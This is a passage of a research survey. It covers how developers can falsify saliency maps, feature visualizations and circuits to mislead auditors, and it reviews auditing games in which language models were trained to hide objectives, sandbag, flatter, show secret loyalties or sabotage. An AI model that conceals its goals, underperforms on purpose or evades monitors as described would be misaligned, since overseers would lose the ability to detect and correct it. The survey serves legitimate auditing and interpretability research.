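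Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never expose a developer who cites a lawful rule to hide an unlawful one, because some lawful rule always gives the same decision. For a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible lawful rules do. The developer doesn't need artificial inputs for this, because a single case constrains the rule at only one point and the customer can't see what the rule would do with anyone else.

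Two people with identical lawful features but different decisions can expose the lie, because the service must be using something else to tell them apart. At least one such pair exists whenever a model uses a forbidden trait, but finding it may take many queries. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small networks on the German credit data and swapped sensitive features between real profiles. Swapping all four (employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign nationality) changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

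From these rates, Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% sure of finding an inconsistency. If each pair has the average chance p of revealing one, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01 for the number of pairs n gives only about 106 and 1,700. They present their numbers as evidence that detection is hard. That is true for a rejected customer, but an auditor could easily automate a few thousand queries unless the service limits them.

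The method works less well on the loan model in the running example, because the application form does not ask for race. Changing the postcode wouldn't show whether the model uses it as a stand-in for race.

A service might also recognise an auditor's queries and answer them differently. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that, in its formal model, an auditor with only one source of answers cannot detect fairwashing without an outside reference. It proposes adding a second, trusted source, and shows how the chance of detection depends on how well the two can be compared. For the loan model, auditors might collect decision letters from real applicants. Le Merrer and Trédan also suggest cryptographic proof that the service computed its explanation correctly.

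### Can post-hoc explanations work between opponents?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than any particular manipulation. They contrast cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, with adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue. They focus on explanations of individual decisions based on tabular data, the kind of data the loan model uses.

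The argument starts from the conflict of interest, because the bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest, whether or not it is informative. A complicated model has no unique true explanation, so the bank can choose among many plausible ones by varying the explanation method, its settings, the reference data or the exact form of the model. An examiner therefore has no principled way to call the chosen explanation wrong. An examiner who can query the model to check an explanation could also use the same queries to test the decisions directly, so the explanation is redundant.

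Bordt and colleagues support the claim about choice with experiments that involved no manipulation. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant, each a set of changes that would have reversed the decision. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different, even for patients who got the same prediction from both. On a breast-cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a 96% accurate classifier were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

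The conflict of interest exists in many audits but not all. The company that sells the loan model might want to find discrimination before a court does. Bordt and colleagues also note that someone who expects a long relationship has a reason to explain honestly, because a false explanation could damage the other side's trust in them later. This helps only if the other side can discover that the explanation was false.

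Some of the questions an auditor might ask have one correct answer, so the claim that there is no true explanation is too broad. Slack and colleagues' original model decided by race alone, and both LIME and SHAP correctly identified race before the manipulation. The question of whether changing only a particular applicant's postcode would change the decision also has one correct answer. The ambiguity is greatest when a tool has to divide credit among many interacting features.

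The argument also assumes that the developer produces the explanations. If the auditor runs the tools instead, the developer can influence the explanations only by choosing the form of the model. That is still a serious problem, because Heo and colleagues and Slack and colleagues manipulated explanations in this way. The model's form also matters when the developer is honest, as the diabetes experiment shows.

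The advice to test decisions directly is sound for any feature that appears on the form, but queries can't settle every legal question, and Bordt and colleagues don't claim they can. With the loan model, the auditor has to know or estimate each applicant's race to measure a gap in approval rates. Even then, the gap alone wouldn't show whether the model infers race or responds to lawful differences between applicants. Explanations can still provide leads to check with queries, so Bordt and colleagues' objection is strongest when an auditor treats an unremarkable explanation as evidence that the model doesn't discriminate.

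Where society can't accept giving the developer any discretion, Bordt and colleagues would forbid black-box models and require ones simple enough to read. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that tests this. The loan model with the tax field is a reason for caution, because it is a logistic regression, a standard example of a readable model, and one redundant field made its weights misleading.

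## Manipulated feature visualizations and circuits in image models

An auditor who distrusts a saliency map can change the input and see whether the decision changes. Feature visualizations and circuits describe parts inside a network, so querying the model does not test them directly. Experiments on image networks show that developers can falsify these descriptions too, often with little loss of accuracy. An auditor can detect some of the false descriptions by comparing them with the network's responses to real photographs.

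### A unit that detects feathers and displays a donut

Geirhos and colleagues gave their feather unit the visualization of a donut unit by exploiting the fact that images look little like photographs at every stage of feature visualization, from the initial noise to the finished picture. They trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from images taken at various stages of the process. It was right 99.49% of the time, even though the test images came from units whose images were not used in training.

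They added this classifier to Inception-V1, a well-known image network, and a few units that act as a switch. The switch passes on the original feather unit's response when the classifier detects a photograph, and the donut unit's response when it detects a visualization in progress, so the finished visualization shows a donut. Slack and colleagues used the same idea against LIME and SHAP, with a detector for artificial records.

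Geirhos and colleagues applied the trick to the whole last layer at once, giving every unit another unit's visualization. They could also make units display a chosen picture, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's top answer was right 69.146% of the time before the layer's visualizations were falsified and 68.744% after, because the classifier occasionally mistook a photograph for a visualization.

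Another method from Geirhos and colleagues needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units to a layer of the network ResNet-50 that stay at zero for photographs and dominate when the activation is unusually strong. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change. A developer who wanted to pass an audit would avoid this result, since an auditor would question 512 nearly identical pictures. Swapping visualizations between units is more dangerous because every picture looks normal.

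### Would other settings or unusual photographs expose it?

The standard visualization process shifts, scales and rotates the image slightly at each step. When Geirhos and colleagues switched all of this off, the pictures looked very different, but the classifier recognised them just as accurately. In the manipulated ResNet-50, they also started the process from a photograph instead of noise, and the units still had near-identical visualizations. Keeping the settings secret would therefore have protected an auditor no better than it did against the manipulation of LIME and SHAP.

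Testing on unusual photographs would not have helped much to detect the manipulation either. On 5,878 photographs of things outside the network's categories, the manipulated ResNet-50 gave the same answers as the original every time, and the manipulated Inception-V1 did so 98.62% of the time. An auditor without the original network could not make this comparison.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable audit tool for a third party that did not train the model, although other researchers have proposed using it that way. They also say that a developer manipulating visualizations may rarely be a plausible scenario, and that they built their manipulations mainly as a proof of concept. Their conclusion is compatible with such manipulation being rare, because an auditor can't tell from a visualization whether a particular developer has manipulated it.

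Unmanipulated networks have a milder version of the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that a class's visualizations and photographs produce in an ordinary Inception-V1. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a cat visualization were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. They therefore recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses about a network, not to confirm them.

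Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even if nobody has tampered with the network. Suppose a visualization tool perfectly identified the inputs that give a unit's lowest and highest outputs, along with those outputs, f_min and f_max. An auditor predicting the unit's output on another input could always guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem states that no way of using the visualization guarantees a smaller error, because for every unit there is another with the same extremes on which the prediction is at least that far off somewhere. For example, two units might each read one number between 0 and 1, and both output 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. If one stays at 0 until the input passes 0.5, while the other has reached 1 by then, any prediction for input 0.5 is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. The theorem covers neural networks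 in general and even functions that never fall as their inputs rise. A better guarantee requires strong prior knowledge, such as knowing that the function is a straight line in one variable. The result concerns the worst case, and they cite an experiment in which people used visualizations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs activated a unit more. But in an audit the developer chooses the function, so the worst case is a more serious concern.

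### Comparing visualizations with real photographs

Geirhos and colleagues advise auditors to combine visualizations with real examples from a dataset, but they warn that a developer can manipulate those too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned AlexNet, an older image network, to change which photographs most activated every unit in a layer at once. In the fifth layer, other photographs replaced almost all of the original top examples shown in the paper, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. When they instead promoted photographs of goldfish, goldfish made up some or all of the top ten photographs for many units.

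A list of top-activating photographs shows how a unit responds to real inputs, so a developer can falsify the list only by changing some of those responses. The change can be small. After the goldfish manipulation, the average rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.65, so about 83% of pairs of photographs kept their order. An auditor who looks at the top ten out of more than a million photographs sees only the part the developer altered. Sampling photographs from the whole range of activations would reveal more of the unit's original behaviour.

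The synthetic visualizations hardly changed. One still suggested that the unit detected cats, even though most of the unit's top photographs showed goldfish, so an auditor who used both tools would have noticed a contradiction. But Nanfack and colleagues had not tried to alter the synthetic images, and they caution that the result doesn't show that those images are harder to manipulate.

Nanfack and colleagues also tested a case closer to the loan model, in which a regulator looks for signs of gender bias in the photographs that most activate a network's units. The regulator has no gender labels, but the developer does and uses them to fine-tune the network. The researchers did this to 200 units in AlexNet whose descriptions related to people, making the units respond more similarly to photographs of men and women. The top photographs became more balanced. For one unit, the ratio of the less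 common gender to the more common one among the top 30 almost doubled.

The network's decisions stayed about as biased as before. The share of baseball player photographs that the network recognised differed between the genders by 77 percentage points before the manipulation and 73 after. Overall accuracy was practically unchanged.

In this experiment, the tool's report on the units was largely accurate, because the units did distinguish less between men and women. But it would be wrong to infer that the whole network had become fairer. An auditor could make the same mistake with the loan model if the applications that most activate each unit came from a mix of racial groups while the scores still depended on race.

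### Changing a visualization without adding parts

Geirhos and colleagues added new parts to their networks, but Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) got similar results by fine-tuning existing weights in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. Their method relies on knowing where the visualization process will start, which is possible because standard software begins from the same kind of random noise. Fine-tuning changes how the unit responds to images between that starting point and a picture the developer has chosen, so that each step of the process leads towards the picture. A second training goal keeps the unit's responses to photographs close to what they were before fine-tuning.

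In ResNet-50, the manipulation made the feature visualization for the wolf spider unit show features of a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The forged image included the dog's eyes, the pattern of its fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole scene. The model's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the unit still distinguished wolf spiders from other things almost perfectly. The manipulation had similar success on ten other units.

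Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Bareeva and colleagues trained sixteen small image classifiers of different depths and widths and manipulated each one so that the feature visualization of its cat unit showed a goldfish. The narrowest networks lost 30 to 51 percentage points of accuracy, which any auditor would notice, while the widest lost 2 to 5. This trend suggests that large networks have little natural protection against manipulation, although these classifiers were all far smaller than today's leading models.

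Their most realistic example is a weapon detector built on CLIP, a large image model, and deliberately trained to classify every assault rifle as harmless. Before the manipulation, visualizing the detector's internal feature for assault rifles shows a rifle, and an auditor who traced that feature's effect on the output would find that it pushes the answer towards "not a weapon". After the manipulation, the visualization shows a gentoo penguin. The feature detects assault rifles as well as before. The detector still misses all of them and recognises 98.04% of other weapons, down from 99.30%. The fine-tuning took about five minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the search for suitable settings.

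An auditor could have exposed this detector immediately with a behavioural test, by showing it images of rifles. Feature visualization is more useful for flaws that the auditor hasn't thought to test for. A false picture also hides those flaws best, because an auditor who sees a penguin has no reason to suspect that the picture is false.

### Altering both kinds of image, and then the circuit

Cross-checking synthetic images against top-activating photographs works poorly if the developer has manipulated both. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, fine-tuned several networks so that the two changed together. In AlexNet, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.0% when they targeted the fifth layer and to 55.7% when they targeted the fourth. In the larger ResNet-152, it fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

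This manipulation had two weaknesses as a way to pass an audit. Most units in a layer ended up with very similar pictures, which would make an auditor suspicious. In some layers, the manipulation also changed what the units did. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the rank correlation between each unit's old and new responses to photographs averaged 0.75, so the units mostly kept their roles. In the fourth layer it was −0.28, meaning that more pairs of photographs reversed their order than kept it. Where the units' roles changed, the new pictures may be partly accurate.

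Bareeva and colleagues tried the same method on the wolf spider unit in ResNet-50. Accuracy fell to 69% or 59%, depending on the settings, and the visualization came no closer to the Dalmatian than chance variation would explain. The two tests' results are compatible, because Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky had targeted whole layers in the middle of their networks and used different target pictures. Together, the results suggest that altering both kinds of evidence is harder in some parts of a network than in others.

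The 2024 study then examined circuits, using a method by Hamblin and colleagues that scores groups of weights by how much a chosen unit's response depends on them. The method prunes (removes) the low-scoring groups and treats what remains as the unit's circuit. An auditor can then visualize the remaining units to see which features the circuit appears to combine.

The manipulation only partly changed these circuits. For one unit whose visualization had changed completely, at least half of the units shown in each earlier layer of the circuit were the same as before. When Nanfack and colleagues pruned all but 30% of the weights, the unit's original visualization almost fully returned. The fine-tuning had apparently made only superficial changes, which pruning removed.

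An auditor could test for manipulation by visualizing a unit at several levels of pruning and checking whether the picture turns into something else. This doesn't require the original network, but the auditor would need to know how much pruning changes the pictures in networks that haven't been manipulated.

Nanfack and colleagues next designed a manipulation to change the circuits themselves. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of the weights that had mattered most, while keeping the chosen unit's visualization roughly the same. They did this separately for ten units in each of three AlexNet layers. In the earlier layers, the new scores correlated only weakly with the old ones, and the circuits contained mostly different units. Accuracy stayed about the same. Both the old and the new circuits looked plausible, so an auditor would have had no obvious reason to prefer one.

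The manipulation was weaker when applied to thirty circuits at once. The correlation between old and new scores was about 0.6, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and one of the displayed circuits had barely changed. A developer who doesn't know which units an auditor will examine may have to alter many circuits together, so keeping the choice of units secret helps more than keeping the visualization settings secret.

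The experiment does not show whether a developer could hide a harmful computation in this way. The circuits came from an ordinary image network, and one of them appeared to detect circular objects. After moderate pruning, the altered circuits reproduced their units' responses about as well as the original circuits did, so they may accurately describe networks that now compute the same result in a different way. If the loan model's race feature appeared to depend only on harmless inputs, the auditor should check whether the pruned circuit still tracks race. If it does, those inputs carry information about race, whatever their visualizations look like.

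### What an auditor with the weights would notice

An auditor who can run feature visualization can also search the network's internals for signs of tampering. The switch that Geirhos and colleagues built includes a separate classifier that reads the input image directly, and Inception-V1 normally has no such part. Bareeva and colleagues point out that auditors can easily spot additions like this, especially in a standard design. An auditor would have more trouble with a design the developer invented, because unfamiliar parts might have an innocent purpose.

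The switch also leaves other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that only the new unit has a false visualization, while the original feather and donut units inside the switch still have their true ones. An auditor who visualized every unit would find a second unit that displays feathers and could trace where its output goes. The additions to ResNet-50 have a different weakness, because a unit that stays at zero for every photograph has no obvious use. An auditor could run a large collection of photographs through the network and list the units that never respond, although unmanipulated networks may contain some too.

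Fine-tuning adds no separate component for an auditor to find, because the manipulated network has the same layers and number of weights as the original, and only the weights' values differ. If the developer started from a public network, the auditor could compare the two networks' weights, but legitimate fine-tuning would also change them. Bareeva and colleagues checked the visualizations of ten units they had not targeted and found virtually no change, so examining neighbouring units wouldn't reveal the manipulation either.

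The auditor can still test how a feature behaves. If a feature's visualization shows a penguin, the auditor can check whether the feature responds to photographs of penguins. In the weapon detector, penguins activated the altered feature only slightly more than other images did. The feature scored 0.62 at picking out penguins, where guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect 1.00 at picking out rifles. An auditor who tested only penguins would discover that the visualization was wrong but not what the feature detects.

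### How this compares with manipulated saliency maps

| | Explanations of single decisions | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| Why developers have room to manipulate | Gradients and artificial records go beyond what real data constrain | Synthetic images are easy to distinguish from photographs |
| Cost in accuracy | Heo and colleagues lost 0.3 to 3.1 points | Geirhos and colleagues lost at most 0.4 points in standard networks; Bareeva and colleagues lost about 1 point in ResNet-50 |
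| Effect of changing the tool's settings | Slack and colleagues' manipulation still worked | Geirhos and colleagues' manipulations still worked |
| Effect of adding a second tool | Some manipulations also changed other maps, while others barely did | Photographs contradicted the false pictures unless the developer had altered both |
| Direct check | Change the input and compare decisions | Feed in photographs and read the unit's activation |

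An auditor can directly check what a saliency map shows about the postcode using only queries, but needs a unit's activations to directly test a claim about that unit. If a developer supplied finished visualizations and withheld the network, the auditor would have almost no way to check them.

A false visualization can also mislead more widely than a false saliency map, because it misrepresents a unit that may contribute to every decision, not just one. A developer could hide the feature that matters by forging one visualization, as in the weapon detector, and leave every other visualization accurate.

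### Proposed defences

In a revised version of their paper, Bareeva and colleagues propose checking each visualization against the photographs that most activate the same feature. They tested this on two of their own manipulations. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the manipulation, and none of the new top 100 showed a gentoo penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same. The top photograph was now a Dalmatian, but it was the only Dalmatian in the top 100. An auditor who checked only that photograph would have found that it matched the manipulated visualization, but checking nine was enough to reveal the spiders.

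The check works only if the auditor's collection includes what the feature detects. Without photographs of rifles, the top examples would be whatever came closest, and the auditor might misread them. Bareeva and colleagues note that their check relies on labelled test data and may work less well on unusual inputs. They also tested it only against a manipulation designed to preserve the responses to photographs, which is why the check succeeds.

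Another approach is to build networks whose visualizations are harder to falsify. The theorem by Geirhos and colleagues suggests that visualizations can become more informative when a unit's output cannot change quickly as the input changes. Ordinary robustness training, which teaches networks to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, tends to produce this property, but it did not prevent manipulation when they repeated their experiments on a network trained this way. Their classifier still distinguished photographs from visualizations with 99.19% accuracy, without any retraining. Their added units again made the visualizations for a whole layer nearly identical, while the network's accuracy fell only from 63.924% to 63.784%.

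A developer who expects the photograph check has to alter the unit's responses to photographs too, as Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky did. Auditors can make this harder by collecting their own photographs, keeping them private until they have the weights, and examining many more than the top ten. The developer would then have to change the unit's responses across much of their range, for photographs the developer has never seen, and larger changes leave less of the original behaviour to hide.

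## Tests in which auditors look for traits hidden in language models

The experiments on image networks showed how a developer can manipulate a tool's report, but they didn't test whether an auditor could tell from the model alone that something was wrong. Auditing games test this. One team trains a model to have a hidden trait, and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is or how it was planted. Because the first team knows the trait, researchers can measure how often the auditors are right, which they can't do in a real audit.

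The idea for these tests comes from posts on AI safety forums. In one proposal, an attacker gives a model the largest flaw they think they can hide, and the auditor must find and describe it without seeing the original model. Another proposal adds a judge and has the team that plants the flaw make the test harder each time the auditors pass. Both were meant to test interpretability in the worst case. Most of the tests researchers have since run are easier.

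### A model with a secret motive

Several later studies reuse an auditing game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks and colleagues (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describes how a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was given this objective. The model first trained on text that included invented documents about a non-existent paper by Oxford researchers, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and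 to conceal this.

To win one auditing game, teams had to find the hidden objective that connected a model's odd habits; spotting a single habit, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe, was not enough. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams succeeded. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly had a 0% success rate in that study under realistic conditions.

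Interpretability tools may deserve only part of the credit for the three wins out of four. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tools that had helped auditors win this game did so by helping them trace the odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in later experiments, AI agents acting as auditors could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. They worry that the sparse features were a complicated way to search the training data. If so, a developer who withheld the incriminating documents would also remove most of the tool's value.

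### AI agents as auditors

A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data won the same game 13% of the time, and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability and data search were both key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the win rate might be lower on an unfamiliar model.

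Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether an agent could win without the training data. Their tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses two modified copies of the audited model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, so a description scores well if it preserves the information in the activation. The trained tools captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

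Anthropic reports that agents with this tool found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without the training data, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. This is a real advance because it doesn't depend on the developer handing over honest data, but it is still far from a dependable audit. Someone who ran twenty such agents would expect about three correct reports, and would have to work out which ones they were.

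The tool's success also depended on where in the network it read. A version trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual preferences but not reward models, so it missed the motive behind those preferences.

Agents sometimes did worse when they had more access. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The second group apparently assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

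### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A test with one planted motive can't show how well a tool works on others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by planting it with either example conversations or invented documents that described it, and by using one of two methods to train the model not to reveal it. The stronger concealment method cut the share of test prompts on which models revealed their behaviour from about 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations, and from about 51% to 2% for those trained on documents.

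An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The table gives success rates across all 56 models for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
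| User sampling with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role. Text completion has it continue raw text instead of answering in a chat, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. A second AI model, the helper, writes many varied prompts for the tool and collects the results.

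White-box tools did less well. They included sparse features, steering (adding a direction to the activations to push the model's answers one way) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The easiest models to audit were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training. On these, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger concealment training, agents did three to four percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. On the hardest group of models, no tool, black-box or white-box, added more than 2.1 percentage points.

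Sparse features clearly helped in one case, where a model had a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found this trait in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, but two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15.

These results are a reason not to assume that access to a model's internals makes an audit better. They are less useful for judging how far to trust an audit that finds nothing. Every model in the collection had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to submit guesses, so the test didn't measure how often an auditor would pass a model that had a hidden behaviour or flag one that had none. The planted behaviours also had to show up in the models' outputs, which suits black-box tools. Those tools would be less suited to auditing a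 loan model that penalised one applicant in a hundred thousand.

### Evidence that the agents did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent it was given to. One reason was that agents often didn't use their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Text completion reliably exposed some behaviours when a helper ran it. Agents left to use it themselves succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time.

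Agents also failed to follow up good leads. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just reproduced the expected test answers. One of its sparse features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the planted behaviour, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Agents could misread black-box evidence too. Petri's reports on another model described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery.

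Other tools led agents to spend time investigating problems that didn't exist. For example, models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better agents may narrow the gap. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, still treats this as an open problem, citing evidence that activation oracles and similar tools give auditing agents no clear gains.

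### A game about deliberate underperformance

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors could accuse innocent models. Sandbagging means that a model does worse on a test than it can, which could make a dangerous model look safe. The planting team submitted five models, three of which were innocent. The other two imitated a weaker model's mistakes unless the prompt contained a hidden signal. The planting team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

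The auditors had access to the models' weights. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how confident they were that each model was underperforming.

| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
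| Oak | Underperformed on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they said they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". But Yew was a copy of a small model that they already knew to be harmless, padded with layers that did nothing. The padding made it look like a larger model, so its weak scores seemed suspicious. Taylor and colleagues note that the rules rewarded extreme answers, so the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence.

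A white-box tool had correctly flagged Cedar in the first phase. Probes trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements gave it high scores on many tests, and no other model scored high so consistently. The auditors saw this but relied on transcripts and prompts instead. Their distrust was understandable, because the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and the auditors had no clean way to correct for that, so they couldn't validate Cedar's scores.

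Fine-tuning worked better. The auditors trained every model except Yew, which they had no time for, on one correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on that test jumped. Cedar's score did, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on the test where it underperformed, and they wrongly became less suspicious of it after training it on other tests. A later check found that training on the right example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The method can also wrongly flag a model, since Baobab, which was not underperforming, gained 10 points on one test.

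Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but probes beat transcripts and prompts in the first phase of this game. The rules may explain part of the difference. Taylor and colleagues let the planting team train its models against black-box methods but not against white-box detectors. The team still tried to confuse the probes by giving the models odd habits, and even this weaker approach caused false alarms.

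### How hard the planting teams tried

Auditors do best when nobody tries to fool them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly classified all five within two hours. Even in this easy test, the agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

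Taylor and colleagues also ran a trial game in which the planting team made only a token effort. Using transcripts and prompts, the auditors identified one of the two underperforming models, grew moderately suspicious of the other and wrongly flagged no others. When the planting team tried harder in the final game, the same methods badly misled the auditors. The two games used different models, so effort may not explain the whole change, but the contrast shows that a success rate means little unless readers know what the planting team did.

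Lamerton and Roger made detection harder by planting a narrow trait. Their models encouraged extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. Five simple black-box methods never exposed this loyalty when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew the name, the highest detection rate for any method and model was 17%. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out the harmful examples, although its precision fell when they were rarer. This defence only works if the developer supplies the real data.

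In these games, the planting team could not train a model against the auditors' white-box tools. Marks and colleagues trained their model not to reveal its motive in its answers, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs not to reveal their behaviour under questioning, but neither team trained its models to evade a sparse autoencoder or a probe. Taylor and colleagues banned such training and cite earlier research showing that developers can defeat monitors that read a model's internals. The success rates of white-box tools in these games are therefore optimistic estimates of how well the tools would work in an audit of an adversarial developer.

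Tests with planted traits could overstate or understate how easily auditors would find a bad trait that an honest developer's model picked up by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a trait through narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make the trait easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training can make a trait harder to detect, because the model doesn't need to reason about its strategy in text that an auditor could read.

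### Manipulating the tools themselves

There is some direct evidence that developers can manipulate explanations of language models. People often use attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each part of its input, to judge which words mattered. Earlier critics had changed these weights after training, which shows little about a real audit because the model would never produce the altered weights itself. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) instead changed the training so that the weights the model computed could mislead an auditor. People also found the resulting explanations more believable than those from a parallel study's method.

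Gradient explanations of text have the same general weakness as saliency maps for images, because much of a model's gradient can change without changing its outputs on real sentences.

Much less is known about manipulating the newer tools. Researchers have begun to study attacks on these tools, and *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a security vulnerability in sparse autoencoders. But the auditing games did not test whether a developer could make the sparse features of a model with a hidden trait look harmless, as developers can with feature visualizations.

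Tools that turn activations into text are unreliable even without manipulation. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that current oracles give vague answers and invent things. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may recover the text the model was reading and answer from that, without detecting anything hidden in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

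Asking an activation oracle to state its confidence as a number gives an auditor no useful signal about which of its answers to trust, as Galke Poech (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*.

Natural language autoencoders also make false claims, though these usually fit the theme of the text. In one case, the tool claimed that a prompt contained a phrase about a white jacket when it didn't. An auditor can catch such errors by checking the prompt, but has no similar check for a claim about the model's motives. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing tasks. They also found that training the tool for too long could make it worse at some of those tasks.

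A tool that reads activations can also learn to miss exactly what an auditor is looking for. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models trained to rely on a secret word without disclosing it. Training an oracle on these models' activations could give it blind spots for particular concepts instead of making it a better specialist, even though no developer was trying to cause this.

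A natural language autoencoder might be more exposed to a developer's influence, because both of its parts start as copies of the audited model, so a developer who shapes the model also shapes the tool's starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think starting from copies helped their tool name the hidden motive, since the copies already contained what the model had learned from the invented documents. Their experiment doesn't show whether the tool would still work if the developer had prepared the model to mislead it.

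## What access to a model's weights can and cannot establish

In AuditBench, white-box tools seldom helped AI agents find a planted behaviour, and the agents did better on some models by just chatting with them. This is evidence against the tools as those agents used them, but weaker evidence against the value of access to the weights, because an auditor who has the weights can do much more than read a tool's report.

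### What an auditor can do with the weights

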